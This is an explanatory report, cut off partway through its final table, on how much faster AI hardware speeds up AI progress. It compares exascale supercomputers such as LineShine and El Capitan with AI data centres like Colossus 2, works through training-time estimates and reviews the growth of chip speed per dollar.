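# Hardware speedups and AI progress: how much exascale computers and new chips add

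## What "faster hardware" and "faster AI progress" mean

AI hardware consists of the chips, memory and connecting networks that developers use to build and run AI models. Chip makers and supercomputing centres regularly announce machines several times faster than the last, and forecasters then have to estimate how much sooner, if at all, AI will become more capable as a result. A chip's speed is the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second, while the speed of AI progress is how much more the best models can do this year than last. Several steps lie between the two, and a large increase in chip speed can speed up AI progress by much less.

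### Operations, number formats and chips

Computing work in AI is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Headlines often confuse FLOP, an amount of work, with FLOP/s, the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Training the Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957, took around 700,000 operations, and training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, according to *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023). A machine running continuously at one exaflop/s, which is 10^18 FLOP/s, would need about 243 days to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training took.

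Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (often many billions) that determine its output. An algorithm runs the model on examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. A language model normally produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.

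Both jobs consist mostly of a huge number of simple multiplications and additions, so developers use accelerators, chips built to do many simple calculations at once. The best known are the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for computer graphics, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A cluster is a large group of accelerators joined by a fast network so that they can share one job. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Because clusters mix chips of different generations and makers, analysts often convert their size into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the largest known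 AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

A figure in FLOP/s means little without its number format, which is how many bits the machine uses to store each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, while a 4-bit number can take at most 16 different values. Using fewer bits lets a chip do more operations per second and move less data, but makes the results less accurate. An exascale computer sustains at least an exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic on a standard test. Physical simulations often need that precision, while AI developers mostly train in 16 or 8 bits, so the same chip's useful speed can differ between the two groups. Nvidia advertises its DGX B300 server as 1.5 times as fast as the DGX B200 in 4-bit arithmetic, but the 64-bit speed of each chip fell from 37 teraflop/s (trillions of operations per second) in the B200 to 1.2 in the B300.

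The 4-bit figure does not cover a whole training run either. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares ways of training models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters in Nvidia's 4-bit format. It finds that some layers have to stay at higher precision for a model to recover its accuracy, so those layers run at the slower speed.

Neuromorphic chips, such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, imitate the brain's neurons, which signal to one another in brief spikes. In *What is neuromorphic about neuromorphic computing?*, Chakrabartty, Thakur and Andreou (2026) concede that the sources of any advantage over GPUs are not yet understood. Today's leading models run on ordinary multiplication and addition instead of spikes, so the hardware relevant to their progress is non-spiking, including GPUs, TPUs, and newer designs such as wafer-scale and photonic chips.

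### Four things called speed

Even with the number format fixed, "faster" can refer to any of four measurements. Peak speed is the most operations per second the chip could perform with no delays. Operations per dollar, or price-performance, is peak speed divided by the chip's price. Operations per watt is peak speed divided by the chip's power draw. Latency is the delay before a single answer arrives.

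They can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose two hypothetical chips each run a language model with 80 billion parameters, using one byte (8 bits) per parameter.

| | Old chip | New chip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 1,000 teraflop/s | 2,000 teraflop/s | twice as fast |
| Price in dollars | 20,000 | 50,000 | |
| Speed per dollar | 0.05 teraflop/s | 0.04 teraflop/s | 20% worse |
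| Power draw | 1,000 watts | 1,600 watts | |
| Speed per watt | 1 teraflop/s | 1.25 teraflop/s | 25% better |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes/s | 3.2 terabytes/s | |
| Delay per token, one user | 20 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds | 25% worse |

The last row is the surprising one. How can a chip with double the arithmetic answer more slowly? The reason is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a single chip with short prompts:

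time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, C the chip's FLOP/s, and b the number of requests the chip handles together. The left-hand term is the time to read the whole model from memory, which the chip must do for every token. The right-hand term is the time for the arithmetic. With one user on the old chip, reading takes 20 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 0.16 milliseconds. Doubling the peak speed cuts the arithmetic to 0.08 milliseconds, a saving too small for the user to notice.

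Peak speed starts to matter when many people use the chip at once, because the chip can then read the model once for all of them. By Erdil's formula, the old chip keeps its arithmetic units fully busy at 125 simultaneous requests and the new one at about 312. At those loads, the old chip produces 6,250 tokens per second in total and the new one 12,500. The company running the service doubles its total output, but each customer waits longer. Spreading the model over several chips shortens the reading time, but the chips then spend time exchanging results. In Erdil's model, adding chips beyond a certain number slows the answer down.

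A model can also respond faster without becoming more capable. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes a premium-priced option that generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from the same Claude model, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". Faster inference can improve capability indirectly if the developer uses the time saved to have the model generate more intermediate reasoning before it answers, which helps many recent models on hard problems.

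The right measure of training hardware depends on what limits the developer. A developer with a fixed budget should compare hardware by operations per dollar, and one with a fixed electricity supply by operations per watt, neither of which can be determined from peak speed alone.

### Three ways to express progress

Forecasters also need a unit for AI progress. Three are in common use, and they do not measure the same thing.

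Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes its growth as the increase in raw computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance without new algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a new method has a gain of f if it matches the old method's result with 1/f of the compute. If the old method needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the new one needs 10^25, f is 3. Recent estimates of growth roughly agree. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute grows about 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 2 to 6 times, so effective compute grows about 10 to 30 times a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives "over 10x per year". The gain can depend on scale, so a gain that researchers measure on small models may not hold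 on large ones.

Unlike effective compute, which measures the inputs to a model, the time horizon measures what the model can do. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to attempt tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR cautions that the result measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone. The agents usually finish much sooner than the humans did. The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking, which much paid work lacks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on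 this set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, merges many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years at most, since early models all fail it and later ones all pass. Epoch AI gets round this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

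expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4, a model at 140 should score 25% and one at 150 should score 72%.

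The calculation uses benchmark scores and no information about compute. This helps forecasters, because the index doesn't assume anything about the effect of hardware. The method's weakness is that it assumes one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, say plainly that this assumption is false, and they found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, their capability score closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Each gain of a given size on the index therefore corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by roughly the same factor, so ten points a year and a steady doubling time can describe the same progress.

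### A higher level or a faster rate

If a new chip makes next year's best model better than it would have been, it raises the level of AI capability. It also raises the rate of improvement only if that gap keeps widening in later years. Writers who report "acceleration" often don't specify which they mean, although the two lead to very different long-run forecasts.

The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, is the best recent case of a jump in AI capability followed by faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. On three of them, including the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, the best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The fourth, an index of unusual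 machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the change may be narrower than it looks. None of the causes Epoch AI suggests is a new chip, although one, heavier use of compute at inference, needs plenty of hardware.

Rates are sometimes easier to measure than levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can therefore rely more on the doubling time than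 on any one model's horizon.

### From advertised speed to pace

Getting from an announcement to a forecast means following a chain:

advertised speed → usable speed → training compute → effective compute → capability → pace

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of the old chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a real workload uses. That gives about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, somewhat more than GPT-4's. The new chip is advertised as twice as fast, but if its slower memory cuts utilisation to 30%, usable speed per chip rises from 400 teraflop/s to 600, which is only 1.5 times as fast. Memory bandwidth, network delays and number formats can all make the usable gain smaller than the advertised one.

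Training compute also depends on how many new chips the developer can use. If the developer can replace all 10,000, training compute rises by 50%. If the budget is fixed, the money for 10,000 old chips buys only 4,000 new ones, and training compute falls by 40%. If electricity is the limit, the same supply runs 6,250 new chips, and training compute falls by about 6%. Chip production and data-centre construction can also limit the number. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to build.

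Better algorithms then multiply training compute to give effective compute. Those algorithms would usually have arrived with the old chips too, so a forecaster who credits them to new hardware overstates its effect. The link from effective compute to capability rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute. These laws have diminishing returns, so 1.5 times the compute makes a model somewhat better, but far less than 1.5 times better. They also depend on having enough good data to go with the extra compute. Bengio and colleagues list data among the things that could slow progress, along with energy, chips and investors' willingness to pay for training runs that may soon cost between $1 billion and $10 billion each.

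Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, partly because of better chips and partly because of larger clusters and longer runs. At that rate, a single 1.5-fold gain is worth about three months of growth. The trend already includes the usual chip improvements, so adding this gain on top would count it twice unless the new chip improves on its predecessor by more than chips usually do. Even then, the pace of AI progress rises permanently only if later generations keep up the larger improvement and researchers, who can need a long time to learn whether a new method has worked, can make use of it.

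## Reading the speed figures of an exascale computer

A forecast based on a hardware announcement starts with an advertised speed, but an exascale computer has several. LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic. On three standard tests it reached 2.198, 0.022 and 7.92 exaflop/s. All three results are correct, although the highest is 360 times the lowest. To estimate what the machine could do for AI, a forecaster has to pick the relevant result and compare it with the speed of an AI data centre in the same number format.

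The speed figure reported in headlines comes from the TOP500, a list of supercomputers published every June and November since 1993. It ranks machines by their result on one test, HPL. LineShine entered the list at number one in June 2026 and kept that place in November. It was the first Chinese machine to lead since 2017.

### Three tests and three different orders

The High Performance Linpack (HPL) test uses 64-bit numbers to solve a dense system of linear equations, in which every unknown appears in every equation. Solving n equations takes about (2/3) × n³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the running time. The coefficients of a system with 25 million unknowns fill about 5 petabytes of memory, and solving the system takes about 10^22 operations, or 79 minutes at LineShine's speed. That is roughly 17 million operations for every stored number. A chip can fetch a block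 of numbers once and reuse it many times, so HPL results come fairly close to peak.

The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test, HPCG, solves sparse equations, as insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) explains. Each equation contains only a few of the unknowns, as in a simulation of heat where the temperature at one point depends directly on the points next to it. The conjugate gradient method starts from a guess and improves it step by step. At each step the computer reads the coefficients from memory again and uses each one for a single multiplication and addition, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. LineShine's HPCG result is the best in the world, but it is 1% of the machine's HPL speed.

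Japan's Fugaku ranks ninth on HPL with 0.442 exaflop/s, about a third of Frontier's speed. It still beats Frontier on HPCG because its processors have unusually high memory bandwidth for their arithmetic speed.

HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test, solves dense equations like HPL's but does most of the arithmetic with fewer bits, then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. The score still uses HPL's operation count, so a higher score means the computer reached the same answer sooner. El Capitan scores 9.2 times as high on HPL-MxP as on HPL, while LineShine scores only 3.6 times as high. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes the smaller gain to LineShine's design, which uses general-purpose processors (CPUs) and has no accelerators with fast low-precision units. Aurora is less than half as fast as LineShine on HPL but 46% faster on HPL-MxP.

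The table gives speeds in exaflop/s for the five exascale machines on the list, with peaks and power from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026).

| System | Peak, 64-bit | HPL | HPL ÷ peak | HPCG | HPL-MxP | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.736 | 2.198 | 80% | 0.0220 | 7.92 | 42.2 |
| El Capitan (US) | 2.821 | 1.809 | 64% | 0.0174 | 16.7 | 29.7 |
| Frontier (US) | 2.056 | 1.353 | 66% | 0.0141 | 11.4 | 24.6 |
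| Aurora (US) | 1.980 | 1.012 | 51% | 0.0056 | 11.6 | 38.7 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1.226 | 1.000 | 82% | no result | below 7.92 | 15.8 |

Only the first column of speeds is theoretical. Engineers calculate a peak by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by their clock rate and by the operations each can do per cycle, and no real program reaches it. El Capitan's theoretical peak is 2.821 exaflop/s and its measured speed is 1.809, which is an ordinary gap. Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* contrasts the peak its owners claim with the "mere" 1.809 it posted, as though the machine had fallen short.

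HPL-MxP is the closest of the three benchmarks to AI training, which consists mostly of multiplying large dense matrices in low precision. HPCG is a poor guide to training speed, because training reuses each number many times once it is on the chip. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of generating text for a single user, so a machine with low bandwidth will be slow at this even if it does well on HPL.

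### One 16-bit scale

Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has no TOP500 entry, so comparing it with El Capitan requires a common unit. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is the most practical choice because that figure is available for most accelerators.

Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2's computing capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate this unit by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The H100 runs 16-bit arithmetic at about 1,000 teraflop/s, half its 8-bit speed, and Nvidia's later Blackwell chips have the same two-to-one ratio. Colossus 2 therefore has a 16-bit peak of about 1,500 exaflop/s.

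The conversion is less reliable for older chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) give national totals in both units, which imply about 1,070 teraflop/s of 16-bit speed per H100-equivalent in the United States but 1,700 in China. This is probably because the paper rates chips with no 8-bit mode by their 16-bit speed, so their H100-equivalent figures understate how fast they are at 16-bit work.

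For the public machines the calculation runs as follows:

- El Capitan had 22% of the speed of the original Colossus in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. They put Colossus at 200 exaflop/s, so El Capitan has about 44.
- Frontier has 75,264 GPUs with a 16-bit peak of 191.5 teraflop/s each, which comes to 14.4 exaflop/s.
- JUPITER's core count on the TOP500 works out at 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU about as fast as an H100. That gives about 23 exaflop/s.
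- For Aurora and LineShine, the HPL-MxP result can serve as a rough floor, since peak must be higher than anything measured.

| System | 16-bit speed, exaflop/s | Kind of figure | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,500 | estimated peak | 100% |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200 | estimated peak | 13% |
| El Capitan | 44 | peak | 3% |
| JUPITER Booster | 23 | peak | 1.6% |
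| Frontier | 14.4 | peak | 1% |
| Aurora | at least 11.6 | measured, HPL-MxP | at least 0.8% |
| LineShine | at least 7.92 | measured, HPL-MxP | at least 0.5% |

Of the five exascale machines, the world's top-ranked supercomputer may well be the weakest for AI training. A speed of one exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic has no special significance for AI, although some forecasters used it as an estimate of the brain's speed.

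Colossus 2 has about 34 times El Capitan's 16-bit peak and about 32 times its power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. That figure is an estimate of what the site can draw, while El Capitan's is a measurement, so the comparison is loose, but the two sites seem to get similar 16-bit speed per watt. Colossus 2 has a higher peak mostly because the AI company bought far more chips.

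The gap may be smaller than 34 to 1 for a single training run, because one run may not use all of Colossus 2. El Capitan is one machine on one network, but Epoch AI defines a data centre as a group of buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not they share a network. Epoch AI also lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2.

### What happened when researchers tried it on Frontier

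A 16-bit peak is still theoretical, and training runs fall well short of it. The best-documented attempt to measure the shortfall on an exascale machine used Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) tested models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

Memory was the first obstacle. Training in mixed precision takes at least 14 bytes per parameter: 6 for two copies of the parameter, 4 for the gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and 4 for the running average that the training algorithm keeps. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs at least 14 terabytes. Each Frontier GPU holds 64 gigabytes, so at least 219 GPUs have to share one copy of the model.

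The team combined several ways of dividing the work among GPUs. One of these, tensor parallelism, splits each layer's matrices across GPUs, which must then exchange results within every layer. This works only over very fast links, and throughput halved when the team split the matrices across GPUs that such links did not connect.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a run of consecutive layers instead, and batches of training text pass from group to group as on an assembly line. This needs less communication, but the later groups have nothing to do at the start of a batch and the earlier ones have nothing to do at the end. In the simplest schedule the idle time, as a fraction of working time, is

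(p − 1) ÷ m

where p is the number of stages and m the number of small pieces into which the batch divides. With 16 stages and 64 pieces, the idle time is 23% of the working time. With 256 pieces it falls to 6%. In the team's tuning experiments, the size of these pieces affected speed more than any other setting.

With the best settings, the GPUs reached 38.4% of their peak speed on the 22-billion-parameter model, 36.1% on the 175-billion-parameter model and 32.0% on the trillion-parameter model. The two larger models also scaled well. When Dash and colleagues increased the work in proportion to the number of GPUs, scaling efficiency stayed at 100% up to 1,024 GPUs for the 175-billion-parameter model and 3,072 for the trillion-parameter model. When they kept the total work fixed and added GPUs, efficiency was 89% for the 175-billion-parameter model and 87% for the trillion-parameter model.

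This was good engineering, but many readers mistook it for a completed training run. Headlines announced that Oak Ridge had trained a trillion-parameter model on a small part of Frontier. Lockwood pointed out in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier* that no such model existed. The team had run some data through a network of that size only long enough to get a steady speed reading. They state in their introduction that they did not aim to train the models to completion.

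The paper estimates that the full training run, on 20 trillion tokens, would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, using the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. At the measured speed, 3,072 GPUs would need about 20 years, and all of Frontier would need about 300 days if the efficiency held. Lockwood gives much shorter times, between 4 and 146 days on the whole machine for 1 to 30 trillion tokens, but his rough calculation assumes that every GPU runs at peak. At 32% of peak, those times would roughly triple.

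The efficiency might not hold across the whole machine, since 3,072 GPUs are only 4% of Frontier. If it did, Frontier would train at about 4.6 exaflop/s. That is 3.4 times its HPL result but only 40% of its HPL-MxP result, so even HPL-MxP, the most relevant of the three tests, would overstate training speed by a factor of 2.5.

Software can change this figure considerably. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) reports results for models of 10 and 20 billion parameters on up to 384 GPUs. An existing method for reducing network traffic raised speed per GPU by up to 40.5% over a basic version, and arranging the data to suit Frontier's internal links added another 70.7%. Together, the two changes give about 2.4 times the speed on the same hardware.

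### How long El Capitan would need

The same arithmetic works for El Capitan, which has newer AMD accelerators than Frontier:

time = training compute ÷ (16-bit peak × utilisation)

If it achieves the 32% that Frontier reached on the trillion-parameter model, its usable speed is about 14 exaflop/s. The size of a frontier run is harder to determine because the leading companies rarely publish it, but two rough estimates are possible.

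The lower estimate for a frontier training run comes from Pilz and colleagues, who found that the largest company-owned systems have consistently been about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. A tenth of Colossus 2, running for 100 days at the 40% utilisation they assume, would perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The higher estimate starts from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the trend in training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since then, which would put a frontier run at 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

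| Training run | FLOP | El Capitan | All of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 17 days | 12 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | 99 days | 3 days |
| Frontier run, lower estimate | 5 × 10^26 | 14 months | 12 days |
| Frontier run, higher estimate | 3 × 10^27 | 7 years | 75 days |

El Capitan could repeat GPT-4's training in under three weeks. A run at the late-2026 frontier would take it between 14 months and 7 years, even if its owner, the US nuclear weapons agency, gave up all other use of it. Using the HPL figure of 1.809 exaflop/s by mistake would give an estimate of more than two years for the trillion-parameter run in the second row, which is about eight times too long.

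Since the Oak Ridge experiment, public machines have trained complete models, though well below the frontier. In 2025 a group of Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens with Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer. By the six-operations rule, the training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's total. JUPITER has more than twice as many chips as Alps, of the same type, so it should repeat that run in less than half the time if the work spreads equally well.

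### How companies overtook public laboratories

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was a government machine, Oak Ridge's Summit, which had 27,648 Nvidia GPUs and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, a private machine with 200,000 chips and an estimated cost of $7 billion.

Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, TOP500 entries and other public records. They included systems that had AI chips and were at least 1% as fast as the leading system when they started up. They then fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest at launch.

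| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 2.5 times |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times |
| Power needed | 2.0 times |
| Speed, company-owned systems | 2.7 times |
| Speed, public systems | 1.9 times |

The first row is the product of the second and third, so better chips account for only about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from buying more chips. The 64-bit speed of the TOP500's leading machine grew much more slowly, by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023, because government budgets rose slowly and CPUs improved less than AI chips. Companies' share of total AI supercomputer speed rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

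These rates come from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is uneven and includes, for example, about half of Meta's capacity but none of Apple's. Governments disclose more than companies do, so the true corporate share is probably higher than the dataset shows. All the speeds are advertised peaks.

Later data show that growth has probably sped up. The main trend of 2.5 times a year, starting from Colossus's 200 exaflop/s, would give about 920 exaflop/s after 20 months, in November 2026, but Colossus 2 has about 1,500. Part of the excess may come from definitions, since Pilz and colleagues count systems on one continuous campus and Epoch AI's data centres can be looser groups of buildings. But Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the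 earlier study. El Capitan's share of the leading system's speed fell from 22% to 3% over the same 20 months.

### Why so few supercomputers were new in November 2026

Someone who tracked AI hardware through the TOP500 list would conclude, by contrast, that it had nearly stopped improving. The top ten did not change between June and November 2026, and TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new systems, the fewest on record. A year earlier there were 45, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*. The combined HPL speed of all 500 machines rose 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s, according to figures in ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

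*China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) gives the most natural explanation, that AI data centres are taking the new hardware. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. ServerNews instead reads the list as a sign that the supercomputer market has matured, with stable leaders and most of the movement in the lower ranks. Both explanations could be true, and neither source has the evidence on individual purchases needed to tell them apart.

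The list also misses many machines, because owners choose whether to run HPL and submit the result. The Next Platform names China's national laboratories and an American supercomputing centre in Illinois among those that refuse. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that China holds first place but has only 18 systems on the list, against 163 for the United States. A company that runs HPL has to take its cluster off paid work to get a score its customers do not need.

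Chip design adds to the distortion. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia B300s would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could train a large language model, but its 64-bit peak would be only 12 petaflop/s, well below the 22.7 petaflop/s now needed to enter the top 100. As AI chips lose 64-bit speed, HPL results will become a poorer measure of AI capacity, even for machines whose owners submit them.

The ranking's managers may eventually change what it measures. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, reports that the three people who have run the TOP500 are handing it to ACM SIGHPC, a professional society. Lockwood sees this as an opportunity for new ideas about how to define performance.

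### What exascale machines still add to AI

If exascale computers no longer set the size of the largest training runs, they must contribute to AI in other ways, such as simulation. Models that predict weather or the properties of materials often learn from the output of physical simulations, and exascale machines are far better than the newest AI chips at simulations that use 64-bit arithmetic.

Exascale research also contributes published methods, which AI companies seldom provide. Lockwood thinks the Oak Ridge study taught those companies little, since they already split models across GPUs in much the same way. But university researchers can get time on thousands of public GPUs more easily than on private ones, and without a published method they might leave most of that capacity idle. The study also showed that software written for Nvidia GPUs could run efficiently on AMD's. That matters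 to developers waiting for Nvidia chips, and a credible second supplier could increase the total supply of usable hardware.

South Korea's Hangang, the fastest newcomer on the November 2026 list, is a machine of this kind. It has 8,496 GPUs and cost 370 billion won, and Seoul Shinmun's *GPU 8400장 탑재 슈퍼컴 ‘한강’ 본격 가동… K문샷 돕는다* (2026) says it is mainly for scientific research that uses AI. Hangang has about 0.6% of Colossus 2's 16-bit speed, too little to affect the size of frontier models. But it is 24 times as fast as the national machine it succeeds, so Korean scientists could train models for their own fields that they couldn't train before.

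## How much mainstream AI chips improve each year

Epoch AI estimates that chip speed per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a chip released two years after its predecessor should offer about 2.2 times the speed per dollar, so a chip that doubles the speed at the same price falls slightly below the trend.

### Speed per dollar since 2023

Epoch AI starts from estimated sales of 24 accelerators in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter it divides the combined speed of all the chips by their combined price:

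speed per dollar = sum of (speed × units) ÷ sum of (price × units)

Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. A chip that reaches 1,000 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 2,000 in 8-bit scores 16,000 in both formats. Halving the bits therefore raises the score only if the chip's operations per second more than double.

After inflation, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to all twelve quarters and estimated growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Using only the first and last quarters would give about 40% a year.

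The estimate depends on the method because growth was uneven. Until mid-2024, speed per dollar grew only 6% a year. Buyers mostly bought the H100, whose price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell generation then brought a larger improvement. Per dollar, its GB200 chip is about 1.75 times as fast as the H100, and the later GB300 is about 2.3 times as fast. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, and average speed per dollar roughly doubled over that year. Anyone who fitted a trend in mid-2024 would have concluded that chips had almost stopped improving. The 49% estimate depends largely on one change of generation, which is a good reason to take the confidence interval seriously.

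Speed per dollar is hard to compare between makers because Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, but Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. This partly explains why Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's H100. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, speed per dollar could jump without better chips, but only once.

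### Why an older estimate is lower

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed per chip grew 36% a year. Chips have also become more expensive, so speed per dollar has probably grown more slowly.

Rahman's older trend is lower than Epoch AI's newer measure mainly because Rahman counted only 16-bit arithmetic and treated shorter number formats and tensor cores (Nvidia's units for multiplying whole matrices) as additional improvements. The newer measure uses each chip's best bit-weighted speed, which includes both. The older trend also comes from Epoch AI's dataset of accelerator datasheets, in which a rarely bought chip can count as much as a bestseller. It dates from 2024, before Blackwell chips dominated sales.

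A third measure, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), uses 32-bit speed. According to its notes, modern training is faster than this because it uses shorter number formats. The 49% figure is the most useful of the three for a developer with a fixed budget.

### From the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI also compares two Nvidia chips released nine years apart, the P100 (2016) and the GB300. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

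The 200-fold gain weights each operation by its number of bits. The GB300's fastest format has 4 bits and the P100's had 16, so the gain in unweighted operations per second is about 800-fold. When both chips use 16-bit arithmetic, the gain is about 120-fold, from 21 teraflop/s on the P100 to about 2,500 teraflop/s on the GB300.

| How to count | Speed, GB300 ÷ P100 | Growth per year | Growth per dollar per year |
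|---|---|---|---|
| Both in 16-bit | 120 | 70% | 41% |
| Bit-weighted | 200 | 80% | 49% |
| Each in its fastest format | 800 | 110% | 74% |

The bottom row is the one chipmakers would most likely advertise. The middle row matches the growth since 2023, which makes the 49% more believable as a long-run rate, though two flagship chips are a small sample.

### Where a 5,000-fold gain came from

Nvidia reports much faster gains for its own chips. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally, the company's chief scientist, presented a 1,000-fold gain in single-chip speed over ten years. Dally's talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) raised the figure to 5,000-fold over twelve years. Both work out to a doubling every year. The breakdown below is Dally's, except for the factor of 13, which is what remains after accounting for the other factors.

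| Source of the gain | Ten years | Twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
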